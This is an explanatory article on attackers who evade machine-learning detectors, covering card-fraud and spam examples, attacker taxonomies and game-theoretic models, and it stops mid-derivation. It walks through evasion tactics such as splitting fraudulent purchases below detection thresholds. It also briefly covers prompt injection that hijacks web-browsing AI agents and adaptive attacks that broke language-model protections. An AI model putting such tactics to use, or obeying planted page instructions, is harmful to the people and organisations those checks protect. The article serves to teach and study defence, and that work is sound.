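# Attackers who change their behaviour to evade machine learning detectors

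## What it means to evade a detector

Evading a detector means altering something malicious so that a classifier, a program that learns from past examples to sort items into classes, labels it harmless. Organisations use classifiers to detect misconduct in email, software downloads, network traffic, card payments and identity checks, where there is too much for people to inspect. Attackers have good reason to notice what gets through. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) recount in *Adversarial Classification* that the first statistical spam filters worked well until spammers began to insert innocent words into their emails and break up telltale ones with punctuation. Engineers changed the filters to recognise those tricks, and the spammers moved on to new ones. Lowd and Meek (2005) wrote in *Adversarial Learning* that there was ample evidence that adversaries in some domains were "actively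 modifying their behavior to avoid detection".

### From features to a decision

A detector classifies an item, such as an email or a payment, using only its features. Each feature is one measured property, for example whether a certain word occurs, how large the payment is, or how many connections a computer has opened in the past minute. The detector combines the features into a score and labels the item malicious if the score is above a threshold, and harmless otherwise.

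A toy card-fraud detector, with invented numbers, gives a payment 3 points if it exceeds $500, 1 point if the shop is new to the card, and 3 points if it is at least the fourth payment on the card that day. The detector blocks any payment that scores above a threshold of 3. It blocks a $900 purchase at a shop new to the card, which scores 4, but allows a $40 purchase at the same shop, which scores 1.

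Real detectors learn the points, or weights, from examples. In naive Bayes, a simple statistical method common in spam filtering, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in ordinary mail. Words more common in spam raise the score, while words more common in ordinary mail lower it, which is why spammers added innocent words to their messages.

Any such detector makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item that the detector labels malicious, and a false negative is a malicious item that it labels harmless. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, without making the detector any better at telling malicious items from harmless ones. If the toy threshold drops from 3 to 0.5, for example, the detector will also block the $40 purchase. That would stop a thief who made the purchase, but it would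 also block the card's owner every time they tried a new shop.

Where the threshold belongs depends on what each error costs. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, writing from the travel site Booking.com, list the items on the bill. A false positive can cost a sale, lock out a genuine customer or waste an investigator's time; a false negative costs whatever the fraud costs. Some of this, such as damage to a firm's reputation, is hard to price. Suppose, though, that the prices are known, and let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Letting it pass costs on average *p* times the price of a false negative, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) times the price of a false positive. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

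*p* / (1 − *p*) > (price of a false positive) / (price of a false negative).

If a missed fraud costs $100 and a false alarm $5, the bank should block at any odds better than 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5 per cent. (Dalvi and colleagues use a slightly more general version, which also puts a value on correct decisions.)

The rarity of fraud is also a reason to avoid a low threshold. If 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, a detector that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the genuine ones raises 999 false alarms. Even if it catches every fraud, about ten in eleven alarms are false. Investigators have limited hours, and Tax and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue. The defender therefore knowingly lets some fraud pass just below the threshold, because lowering it would raise too many false alarms.

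### What the attacker gains and pays

The attacker wants to get into that strip, but the changes needed may not be worth making. Dalvi and colleagues model this as a formal game between filter and spammer, in which the attacker receives a gain for each malicious item that passes and incurs a cost for each feature he changes. He alters an item only if the minimum cost of getting it through is less than the gain. A spammer could get past nearly any filter by deleting the sales pitch, but the message would then no longer sell anything. Lowd and Meek make the same observation about card fraud, where forgoing certain purchases may lower the chance of detection but also reduces the takings.

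Card fraud is a good running example because the change in behaviour is so ordinary. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) describes fraudsters who learn that one huge transaction is likely to give them away, and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. Against the toy detector, a thief who wants $900 makes six purchases of $150 in one day, each at a shop new to the card. The first three score 1 and pass. The other three score 4, because of the rule about several payments in a day, and the detector blocks them. If he makes three purchases today and three tomorrow instead, all six pass. He still gets the $900, but it takes some extra work and one more day, during which the owner may report the card missing.

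This thief knows the rules. Usually he would have to guess them, so Naveiro and colleagues have the attacker weigh each outcome by how likely he thinks it is. If he thinks the single large purchase has an 80 per cent chance of being blocked, he can expect $180 from it. If he thinks each small purchase has a 10 per cent chance of being blocked, he can expect $810 from all six.

Guessing is harder against a real bank. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points out that a card's past transactions influence whether the next one goes through, so the bank can detect a run of small purchases even when no single purchase looks odd. Feedback also comes late, because human investigators often examine suspicious transactions before the bank blocks the card. The fraudster may not learn which purchase led to the block, and he has a limited number of cards to test with.

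Someone with a great many cards can avoid most of this by charging each card only once, which leaves no run of purchases to find. In an older case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that a group using sham companies had charged more than a million consumers once each, for sums between 20 cents and $10, and had taken over $10 million in all. Charette's *Stealing Millions 25 Cents at a Time* cites a press report with slightly different totals: 1.35 million charges worth $9.5 million, about $7 apiece, over four years. Cardholders disputed only 78,724 of them, just under 6 per cent. According to the same report, most fraud detection systems ignored charges under $10, and scammers knew it. That claim is about scammers in general, and the defendants may have had another reason for keeping the sums small. The FTC stressed that most cardholders either did not notice the charge or did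 not think it worth contesting.

National figures may reflect the same habit. UK Finance (2026), the trade body of British banks, counted 3.2 million cases in 2025 in which criminals used stolen card details to shop remotely, 13 per cent more than the year before. Losses rose only 3 per cent, to £423.5 million, so the average loss per case fell by roughly 9 per cent, to about £132. Across all unauthorised fraud, cases rose and losses fell. The consumer organisation Which? suggests that fraudsters may be choosing lower-value transactions to avoid triggering the banks' defences. But the average would also fall if banks had become quicker at stopping a stolen card after its first few uses, and the totals cannot show which explanation is right.

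A spammer who pads an email with unrelated paragraphs disguises the same offer, while a thief who splits one large fraudulent purchase into six small ones changes his conduct. An intruder who explores a network over three weeks instead of ten minutes also changes his conduct. Research on evasion mostly doesn't make this distinction because the detector receives both kinds of change as changed feature values.

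Attackers also differ in how easily and how freely they can make these changes. Padding a message takes little effort, and the spammer directly chooses the words that the filter counts. Tax and colleagues note that fraudsters can change their feature values only indirectly, through what they do on the platform. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* that every modification to a network attack must leave the campaign able to achieve its purpose.

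### Data that change because of the detector

All detectors become outdated because they learn from past data, and the relationship between features and the right label changes over time. This change is called concept drift, and much of it has nothing to do with attackers. Tax and colleagues mention seasonal patterns, the COVID-19 pandemic and alterations to a shopping site, all of which change how genuine customers behave. The standard remedy is to notice the change and retrain on newer data.

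Evasion produces another kind of drift, which depends on the detector. Dalvi and colleagues noted in 2004 that existing methods allowed the data to change over time but did not allow that change to be "a function of the classifier itself". If the bank had installed a different detector, the fraud would have changed but the Christmas shopping would not. A rule that penalises payments over $500 encourages frauds of $499, and a rule set at $200 encourages frauds of $199.

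*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) defines adversarial drift as a change in the malicious items only, which depends on the classifier in use and is meant to defeat it. Sethi and Kantardzic infer that if the attackers' next move depends on the detector, the detector's designer has some influence over that move.

The two sorts are hard to tell apart in live data. Tax and colleagues report that fraudsters tend to shift gradually, doing more of what succeeds and less of what fails, and occasionally retry an old trick to see whether it still fails. Changes to the site itself tend to happen all at once. This difference helps, but the same researchers list separating the two as an open problem and acknowledge that little is known about how fraudsters respond to being blocked. Loose vocabulary adds to the difficulty, because security researchers commonly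 call every such shift "concept drift". *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection, notes this usage and follows it. A reported drift in malware data may therefore include both deliberate evasion and changes in harmless software. Michel and colleagues are more careful about network attacks, where they call drift "partly adversarial". Attackers there change their tactics because security teams track them.

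*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys a more general theory of models that change the data they make predictions about. Ordinary machine learning treats the distribution of data as fixed, but here it is D(θ), which depends on the settings θ of the model in use. This can happen without anyone being hostile. If a navigation app sends every driver down the fastest road, the road clogs and the prediction fails. Evasion is the case in which the people who react to the model want it to be wrong.

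The theory also covers retraining. When a bank retrains on today's fraud, it gets new settings θ′, the fraudsters respond to those, and the data become D(θ′). If the loss and the response are both well-behaved enough, repeated retraining settles at a stable point, which is a model that does as well as possible on the data that results from its use. That model may not be the best one overall. The bank could end up with a detector that fits small frauds very well, even though a quite different detector would have let fraudsters steal less. The basic theory assumes that people respond to each model as though it were the first they had met, which is unrealistic for fraudsters who retry old tricks. Extensions of the theory drop that assumption.

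### Names for the attacks, and for what the attacker knows

In an evasion attack, the kind described so far, the attacker changes only the items he submits to a finished detector. In a poisoning attack, he interferes with the detector's training, typically by planting or altering some of the examples from which it learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes the two by timing, with poisoning at the training stage and evasion after deployment.

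One act can have both effects. Fraud detectors get some of their labels from card issuers' reports of fraud. If a bank had treated undisputed payments as genuine, about 94 per cent of the tiny charges in the FTC case would have gone into its training data as examples of legitimate payments, even if no one had planned it.

A query is an item that someone submits to a detector to see how it responds. The response may be only a label, or it may include the detector's confidence. For example, according to *Trident* (2026), another paper on malware detection, malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, read the results, and revise the code until nothing detects it.

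Researchers classify attackers by goal, knowledge and capability, and use three terms for how much an attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the design of the model. Few real attackers know this much, but assuming they do lets a defender test against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what they can learn from the detector's answers. The card thief who sees only approvals and refusals is close to this. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, such as a former bank employee who remembers which features the fraud detector uses but not their weights.

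## Classifying attackers by goal, knowledge and capability

Suppose five attackers target the same bank's fraud detector. A thief with one stolen card wants any goods worth $900 and sees only whether each payment goes through. A former employee of the bank also has a stolen card, but she has promised a buyer one particular $900 watch, and she remembers which features the detector uses. A ring with thousands of card numbers makes tiny charges that most cardholders never dispute, so that the bank will retrain the detector on them as genuine payments and later let through larger charges of the same kind. A shopkeeper uses stolen cards at a competitor's shop until the detector associates that shop with fraud and blocks its honest customers. An investigator works at an online shop that receives a risk score from the bank for every payment, and he uses the scores to find out whether one customer's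 past payments were in the detector's training data.

The investigator would not mind if the bank refused every payment he submitted, so a bank that worries only about missed fraud will overlook him. Researchers classify such attackers under several schemes, which do not always classify the same person the same way.

### Influence, violation and specificity

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sort attacks along three axes. The influence axis separates causative attacks, which change the training data, from exploratory attacks, which look for weaknesses in the detector without changing its training. The ring and the shopkeeper are causative attackers, and the other three are exploratory. The término "exploratory" poorly describes a thief who may succeed at the first attempt. Biggio and Roli (2018), in their review *Wild Patterns*, note that researchers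 more commonly speak of poisoning and evasion.

On the security violation axis, an integrity attack makes the detector label malicious items harmless, which is what the thief, the former employee and the ring want. An availability attack causes so many errors, both false positives and false negatives, that the detector becomes useless. The shopkeeper wants this to happen to one shop. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy attacks to the scheme, which cover the investigator. In these, someone uses the detector's responses to obtain confidential information.

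An attack's specificity ranges from targeted to indiscriminate. A targeted attacker cares about one item or a few, as the former employee cares about her watch. An indiscriminate attacker will accept any error of the right sort, and the thief is close to that end of the range.

Leaving privacy aside, the axes give eight classes of attack, which *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates with spam. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur cannot distinguish the two. If it retrains on the harmless version as ordinary mail, it will let the pitch through later. In an exploratory availability attack, the spammer puts the victim's address in the "From"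 line of a large spam campaign, and the victim's inbox fills with bounced messages and angry replies. Exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system are rare. Barreno and colleagues suspect that someone who wants to disrupt a service but cannot influence its training has easier ways to do it.

The violation axis classifies attacks by the kind of error they cause, regardless of the attacker's motive. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack that made the SpamBayes spam filter useless by controlling only 1 per cent of its training messages. The attack emails contained a very large vocabulary of ordinary words. After training on these emails as spam, the filter gave each of those words a higher spam score, so legitimate mail that used them began to look like spam. As Huang and colleagues explain, a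 user who keeps losing legitimate mail is likely to switch the filter off, and will then see the spammer's advertisements. This spammer has the same goal as any other, but counts as an availability attacker because he achieves it through false positives.

Huang and colleagues also describe the contest as a game with four steps:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, *H*.
2. The attacker chooses two procedures, one for tampering with the training data and one for tampering with the items that the finished detector will face. He may know *H* when he chooses.
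3. The defender collects training data, including whatever the attacker has put there, and *H* produces the detector, *f*.
4. New items arrive, including the attacker's, and the players compare the detector's label for each item with the right one.

An exploratory attacker does not interfere with training. In Barreno and colleagues' version of the game, each label has a cost, *C*(*x*, *f*(*x*), *y*), which depends on the item *x*, the detector's label *f*(*x*) and the correct label *y*, and the players sum these costs over all items. The axes then describe where the high costs lie: on false negatives for an integrity attack, and mostly on false positives for an availability attack. A targeted attack concentrates them on a few items.

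In step 2 the attacker chooses a procedure rather than a finished list of items, so the items can depend on the detector. For example, the toy detector from the previous section blocks any payment of more than $500 at a shop new to the card, and the fourth and later payments of a day at such shops. A thief whose procedure is "study the detector, then pick the plan that costs the bank most" will divide his $900 into payments that neither rule blocks.

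Barreno and colleagues assume for simplicity that each loss to the defender brings the attacker a similar gain, though they say the assumption is not essential to their argument. It clearly fails for card fraud, because a bank loses money when it wrongly blocks an honest customer, but the thief gains nothing. A shopkeeper does gain if the blocked customer then comes to him.

### The attack as the best allowed change

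A bank can classify an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability and still not know what he will do. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) wanted designers to simulate attacks before deploying a detector, which requires a description of the attacker exact enough to use in calculations.

An attacker's goal can be written as an objective function, a quantity that he tries to maximize or minimize. In an indiscriminate integrity attack, he might try to maximize the fraction of malicious items that the detector mislabels. An attacker who wants to reconstruct a particular user's fingerprint from a detector's answers would try to minimize the number of queries he needs.

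An attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the detector's parameters (such as its weights), and any feedback the detector gives him. His capability is his control over data: whether he can influence training, whether he can change how common malicious items are, how many items he controls, and which features he can change and by how much. Some features can't be changed independently, and a malicious program must still work after the changes.

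Biggio and Roli put the whole scheme into one formula:

*D*\* ∈ arg max *A*(*D*′, *θ*), over all *D*′ in Φ(*D*).

Here *D* is the set of malicious items the attacker starts with, and Φ(*D*) contains every altered version of *D* he can submit. *A*(*D*′, *θ*) measures how well *D*′ serves his goal, given his knowledge *θ*. The best attack, *D*\*, is the version with the highest score, or any one of the tied versions if several share it.

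For the thief, let Φ contain four ways of dividing $900 among shops where the card has not been used before, and let *A* be the amount he can expect to take. If he needs a second day, there is a 10 per cent chance that the owner has reported the card missing by then. Suppose he knows every rule except the amount above which a payment counts as suspicious. He thinks this limit is equally likely to be $200, $400, $500 or $1,000.

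| Plan | Expected takings if he knows the limit is $500 | Expected takings if he has to guess the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One payment of $900 | $0 | $225 |
| Two payments of $450 on one day | $900 | $450 |
| Three payments of $300 on one day | $900 | $675 |
| Six payments of $150 over two days | $855 | $855 |

A thief who knows the limit makes two or three payments in an afternoon. One who has to guess is better off making six small payments, which pass whichever limit is right. Both thieves have the same goal and can make the same changes, so they behave differently only because they know different things.

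Biggio and Roli recommend repeating such a calculation while enlarging Φ, for example by letting the thief have ten cards and then a hundred. They call the plot of the detector's accuracy against the strength of the attack a security evaluation curve. A detector that is more accurate when nobody attacks it may lose accuracy faster as the attack grows, so a bank that compares detectors only on past payments can pick the wrong one.

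An attacker who doesn't know some component of the detector can estimate it. Typically, he knows the features and the kind of algorithm, and gathers data similar to the training data. He labels this data with the detector's outputs, if he can get any, and trains a surrogate model, which he uses in place of the real detector to plan his attack. Biggio and Roli classify this as a gray-box attack.

They also argue that even a black-box attacker knows something about the detector. He knows what it is for, so he knows roughly what data it was trained on, and he must have some idea of what kind of feature it uses. For example, if a malware detector runs each program and records its behaviour, adding code that never runs will not change the result. An attacker who didn't understand this could send queries for a long time and learn nothing from them.

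The formula assumes a rational attacker who finds the best option open to him. Many attackers do less, including the phishers in Vassilev and colleagues, who mostly relied on cropping, masking or blurring images. A defender can tolerate this mismatch because it makes the calculation overstate the damage. An error in Φ is worse. If the bank forgets that a thief can wait until tomorrow, it will correctly calculate his best attack among the options in Φ and still miss the one he uses.

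### Stages, capabilities and the goal of misuse

The NIST taxonomy of March 2025, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers far more kinds of attack than the earlier schemes and gives each a catalogue number. For systems that predict or classify, it sorts attacks by the stage of learning (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal (availability, integrity or privacy), capability and knowledge (white-box, gray-box or black-box).

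There are six capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, or the test data (the items the finished model receives), and may have query access. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction: the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels. The ring works under this restriction, since the labels depend on which charges the cardholders dispute.

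Vassilev and colleagues link each class of attack to the capabilities it needs. A backdoor attack, for instance, teaches the model to respond to a hidden mark, and usually requires control of both training data and test data. The ring would be using a backdoor if it made all its tiny charges end in 37 cents and later relied on that ending to get a charge of $400.37 accepted. The bank would stop the attack if it could keep out either the tiny charges or the later one.

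The taxonomy has a fourth goal, "misuse enablement", for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content instead of labels. An attacker with this goal wants the system to work well, but for a purpose its owner forbids, and so tries to get around the owner's restrictions, such as those meant to stop the system producing harmful material.

Drawing on industry reports, the US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a possible case from February 2026, in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a widespread attempt to get into other people's devices. He had a customer's access to the AI services and passwords stolen in earlier incidents, which worked because the devices had weak passwords and did not ask for a second proof of identity. He did not need to control or understand the AI models.

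He belongs under misuse enablement if he had to get round the services' restrictions, because he then attacked the AI systems as well as the devices. If the services simply answered requests that looked like routine network administration, he did not attack the AI in NIST's terms. The classification does not depend on the harm to the devices' owners, which was the same in either case.

NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the taxonomy on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The draft focuses on agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence, and still classifies attackers by goals, capabilities and knowledge.

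### Two words with two meanings

Barreno and colleagues in 2006 and Huang and colleagues in 2011 defined an availability attack as one that causes a large number of classification errors. Vassilev and colleagues define it as one that disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to a service. An attacker can do that without causing any classification errors, for example with an "energy-latency" attack, which submits queries that take the model unusually long to process. Their taxonomy also includes the older meaning under the name "availability poisoning", which degrades a model's performance on all items.

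In 2006 the shopkeeper would clearly have been classed as a targeted availability attacker, because he makes the system unusable for one business. Vassilev and colleagues class poisoning that affects a few chosen items as an integrity violation, because it makes the model produce the predictions the attacker wants. The shopkeeper arguably also disrupts the competitor's access to card payments, which would put him under both headings. A bank that takes "integrity attack" to mean "fraud gets through" will look for false negatives, but the shopkeeper causes false positives.

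"Targeted" also has more than one meaning. In the schemes descended from Barreno and colleagues, it means that the attacker has chosen particular items. In research on image classifiers, it often means that the attacker has chosen a particular wrong label. For example, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call an attack targeted if it succeeds only when the model labels a picture of a cat as a dog, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

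In the second sense, the distinction doesn't apply to a fraud detector, because each payment has only one wrong label. In the first sense, it separates the thief from the former employee. Both senses apply to a face recognition system that can identify thousands of people, because passing as one particular person is a different task from passing as anyone else. Biggio and Roli avoid the confusion by using "attack specificity" for the choice of items and "error specificity" for the choice of label. The NIST taxonomy uses "targeted" for chosen items when it discusses poisoning and for a chosen label when it discusses evasion.

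### What a real attacker may change

Gilmer and colleagues had a larger complaint about research on image classifiers. Researchers had found that they could alter a picture so slightly that nobody would notice, and still make a neural network mislabel it. Many papers then proposed defences and presented them as security measures. More than fifty of these used much the same rules. The attacker receives a correctly labelled picture *x*, drawn at random, and adds a change *δ* to it, subject to

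‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*,

where ‖*δ*‖ is some measure of the size of the change, such as the largest change to any pixel, and *ε* is a small limit.

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by "action space", the set of inputs an attacker is free to submit, and looked for a realistic example of each kind to find out which real attackers would have to obey these rules. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face can show it anything, so the input is unconstrained. Spammers and malware authors have content-constrained input, because the message must still carry the advertisement and the program must still do its damage. A banned visitor who passes a camera while guards watch needs a non-suspicious input, which here means any disguise that looks like a real, uncovered face.

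A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector has less freedom, because the video must still show that match. He can crop it, add a wide border or film it off a television, and his viewers will put up with this because they want to see the fight. Gilmer and colleagues call such a change a content-preserving perturbation. The most restrictive action space allows only indistinguishable perturbations, which are changes to a given item that no human could detect. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would be limited to such changes.

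The size of *δ* is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most pictures it counts as a large change by the usual measures. An attacker also often has an easier option. Papers commonly motivated the rules with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues answer that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in storms, so the car has to cope with a missing sign however good its classifier is.

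They make a similar point about malware. A malware author can rewrite his own program in any way that keeps it working, so he has no reason to start from a random malicious program and change as few of the detector's features as possible. They do not extend this criticism to earlier security research on spam, malware and network intrusion, much of which used more realistic limits.

They found no example in 2018, but one may still exist, and they accept that there are reasons unrelated to security for studying tiny changes. But at least one current threat model excludes such changes. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) concerns attackers who put instructions on a web page to hijack an AI program that is browsing for someone. The attacker wants the program to take a particular action and, if the defence raises alarms, to take it before the first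 one. He can write visible text on the page and learn from the responses to it, but he may not alter individual pixels.

The thief's action space is content-constrained, since any set of purchases will do if he ends up with the goods. The former employee has to get one particular watch, so hers is closer to content-preserving. She can still evade the toy detector without changing the watch payment, by first buying a $40 strap from the same jeweller. If the jeweller is new to the card, the watch payment scores 4 and the detector blocks it. After the strap purchase, it scores only 3 and passes.

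The scheme by Gilmer and colleagues covers only attackers who want a finished detector to make a labelling error. It leaves out the investigator, who doesn't want an error, and the shopkeeper, who attacks through the training data. It covers the ring only once the larger charges begin. The table classifies all five attackers under each scheme.

| Attacker | Influence, violation, specificity | Objective, knowledge and allowed changes | NIST classes | Action space |
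|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Exploratory, integrity, indiscriminate | Maximise goods obtained; knows approvals and refusals; chooses amounts, shops and days | Deployment; integrity (evasion); test data control, query access; black-box | Content-constrained |
| Former employee | Exploratory, integrity, targeted | Maximise the chance that the watch payment passes; knows the features; can add other purchases | Deployment; integrity (evasion); test data control; gray-box | Content-preserving |
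| Ring | Causative, integrity, indiscriminate | Maximise later takings; knows how the bank gets its labels; adds many charges but cannot label them | Training, then deployment; integrity (poisoning); training and test data control, label limit; gray-box | Content-constrained, for the later charges |
| Shopkeeper | Causative, availability, targeted | Maximise honest payments blocked at one shop; knows that a shop's record counts; adds frauds there | Training; integrity (targeted poisoning); training data control; gray-box | Outside the scheme |
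| Investigator | Exploratory, privacy, targeted | Learn about one customer with few queries; knows the scores; can submit any payment | Deployment; privacy (membership inference); query access; black-box | Outside the scheme |

"Membership inference" is the NIST term for working out whether particular records were in a model's training data.

### How much knowledge to assume

The bank could test its detector against these five people as the table describes them, giving each only the knowledge listed there. Security researchers usually advise assuming that attackers know more. As a standard precaution, Barreno and colleagues assume that attackers know the learning algorithm. They also doubt that hiding the training data helps much, because anyone who understands the problem can guess much of what the data contain. They consider secret features more realistic for a system with few deployments.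 A bank that runs its own detector may be in that position, but a company that sells a malware scanner to the public is not. Anyone with a copy of the scanner can query it as often as they like, and GAO lists a case from June 2026 in which someone had AI agents test malicious code against several security products.

Barreno and colleagues (2010) say they would rather overestimate the attacker than underestimate him. The strongest evidence for this policy comes from defences that seemed to work until someone tried hard to break them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of it and restricted only by the threat model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used such attacks against thirteen published classifier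 defences whose developers all claimed they could withstand an attacker with full knowledge. The attacks got past all thirteen and substantially reduced their accuracy.

By the time Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences, almost every new defence came with an adaptive test, whereas in 2017 almost none had. These tests were often too weak, because researchers commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technical tools, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy worked against all thirteen defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that human and automated attackers who adapted to each defence fully or substantially broke twelve well-known protections for language models.

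The thirteen defences dealt with small changes to a given input, the kind of rule that Gilmer and colleagues criticise. That is not enough reason to dismiss the result, because the two criticisms concern different parts of the threat model. Gilmer and colleagues object to unrealistic limits on what the attacker can do, while Tramèr and colleagues show what happens when a tester's attack makes poor use of what an attacker could know. A bank can accept both points by testing its detector against a simulated thief who has the source code and weights but can do only what a person with a stolen card can do.

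It would need to be careful with the second part, because protection against one set of changes may help little against another. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training, which adds attack examples with their correct labels to the training data, has held up well in tests but does not transfer across threat models. A detector trained on split payments may still miss the strap and the watch.

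The order of moves also matters. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if an attacker settles on a method without looking at the detector, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them, which gives the defender a significant advantage. Catching last month's fraud shows that a detector can work under these conditions, but a thief who reads the current rules before making a purchase is harder to catch.

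Barreno and colleagues warn, however, that making an algorithm more robust against worst-case attacks generally makes it less effective on average. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Suppose that a hardened detector wrongly flags 1.5 per cent of genuine payments and the ordinary one flags 1 per cent. With 99,900 genuine payments, the hardened detector raises about 500 more false alarms, which may not be worthwhile if few of the bank's thieves are clever enough to evade the ordinary one. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a detector may still be useful even if a determined attacker could fool it, for example if the features it relies on are hard to change.

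A bank may want to test its detector against an attacker with full knowledge even if it does not design the detector to stop one. Biggio and Roli suggest treating the result of this white-box test as an upper limit on the damage. That holds only if the simulated attack is a good one, and a simple check is to compare the result with that of a gray-box test. An attacker can always ignore extra knowledge, so having it should never make him do worse. If the bank's simulated white-box thief took $600 and its gray-box thief $855, the white-box test would be faulty. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern "hardness inversion" and say that it appears in a number of published defences. When the tests are sound, the gap between the two results shows how much the detector's secrecy protects the bank. The thief with one stolen card can expect $900 if he knows the $500 limit and $855 if he has to guess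 it, so keeping the limit secret saves the bank $45.

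## A spammer who knows the filter

Dalvi and colleagues assume that the spammer knows the weight the filter gives every word, its threshold, and what each kind of error costs its owner. They also assume that the owner knows what the spammer earns from a delivered message and what each change to it costs him. Nobody has this much information in practice, but assuming it makes it possible to calculate each side's best move.

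### What the two players want

Here + stands for spam and − for legitimate mail. *U*<sub>C</sub>(+, −) is the value to the filter's owner of labelling a legitimate message as spam, where the first sign is the label and the second is the truth. In the experiments a correct label was worth 1, a missed spam −1, and a blocked legitimate message −10, −100 or −1,000. The spammer's utility, *U*<sub>A</sub>, was 20 for a spam that got through and 0 for one that was blocked. From this he subtracts *W*(*x*, *x*′), the cost of turning message *x* into *x*′, which is the sum of the costs of changing each feature. He does not alter other people's legitimate mail.

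Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues state that one always exists if every change to a message either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. Finding an equilibrium is infeasible in general because the number of possible filters grows too fast. Five words, each present or absent, allow 32 different messages and more than four billion ways of labelling them. An equilibrium also doesn't show how to play against someone who plays badly. Dalvi and colleagues therefore let the players take turns. The owner installs an ordinary naive Bayes filter, the spammer finds his best reply to it, and the owner then finds the best reply to that spammer.

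### The cheapest disguise

Naive Bayes treats words as independent, so their contributions to the score simply add up:

log [*P*(+|*x*) / *P*(−|*x*)] = log [*P*(+) / *P*(−)] + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log [*P*(*x<sub>i</sub>*|+) / *P*(*x<sub>i</sub>*|−)].

The left side is the log-odds that message *x* is spam. The filter labels it spam if the log-odds exceed a threshold set by the owner's utilities:

log { [*U*<sub>C</sub>(−, −) − *U*<sub>C</sub>(+, −)] / [*U*<sub>C</sub>(+, +) − *U*<sub>C</sub>(−, +)] }.

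With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the threshold is log(11/2), so the filter blocks a message only if the odds that it is spam are better than 5.5 to 1. With a penalty of 1,000, the odds must be better than about 500 to 1. The *gap* is the message's log-odds minus the threshold, and the spammer has to bring it down to zero or below.

Suppose a message has a gap of 3.0, and the spammer can add three words that lower the score by 1.4, 1.1 and 0.9. The best two lower it by only 2.5, so he needs all three, which lower it by 3.4. If each word costs him 1, the total of 3 is less than the 20 he gains, so he adds them. If each costs 8, the total of 24 is more than 20, so he sends the message unchanged and the filter blocks it.

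For a real message with many possible changes, let *δ<sub>i,v</sub>* be 1 if he changes feature *i* to the value *v* and 0 if he does not, and let *g<sub>i,v</sub>* be the amount by which that change lowers the score. His problem is an integer program, meaning an optimisation in which the unknowns are whole numbers:

minimise Σ *W<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *v*) *δ<sub>i,v</sub>*, subject to Σ *g<sub>i,v</sub>* *δ<sub>i,v</sub>* ≥ gap(*x*),

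with at most one new value for each feature. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage.

Finding the cheapest set of words is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable set of items. The three words lower the score by 0.4 more than necessary, so the spammer can leave out words that lower it by at most 0.4 in total. Those words are the items in the bag, and their value is the money he saves. Here he has to keep all three words because each lowers the score by more than 0.4.

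When all words cost the same, the spammer can add them in order of effect. When costs differ, this kind of shortcut can fail. Suppose the three words cost 1 each and a fourth lowers the score by 3.0 at a cost of 2.5. The word that lowers the score by 1.4 has the most effect per unit of cost, but starting with it brings the total cost to at least 3, while the fourth word alone would have been enough at 2.5. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

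Dalvi and colleagues get round this by rounding the scores and using dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. In tenths, the gap is 30 steps and the original three words are worth 14, 11 and 9. Let *F*(*i*, *w*) be the lowest cost of lowering the score by *w* steps using only the first *i* words. Then

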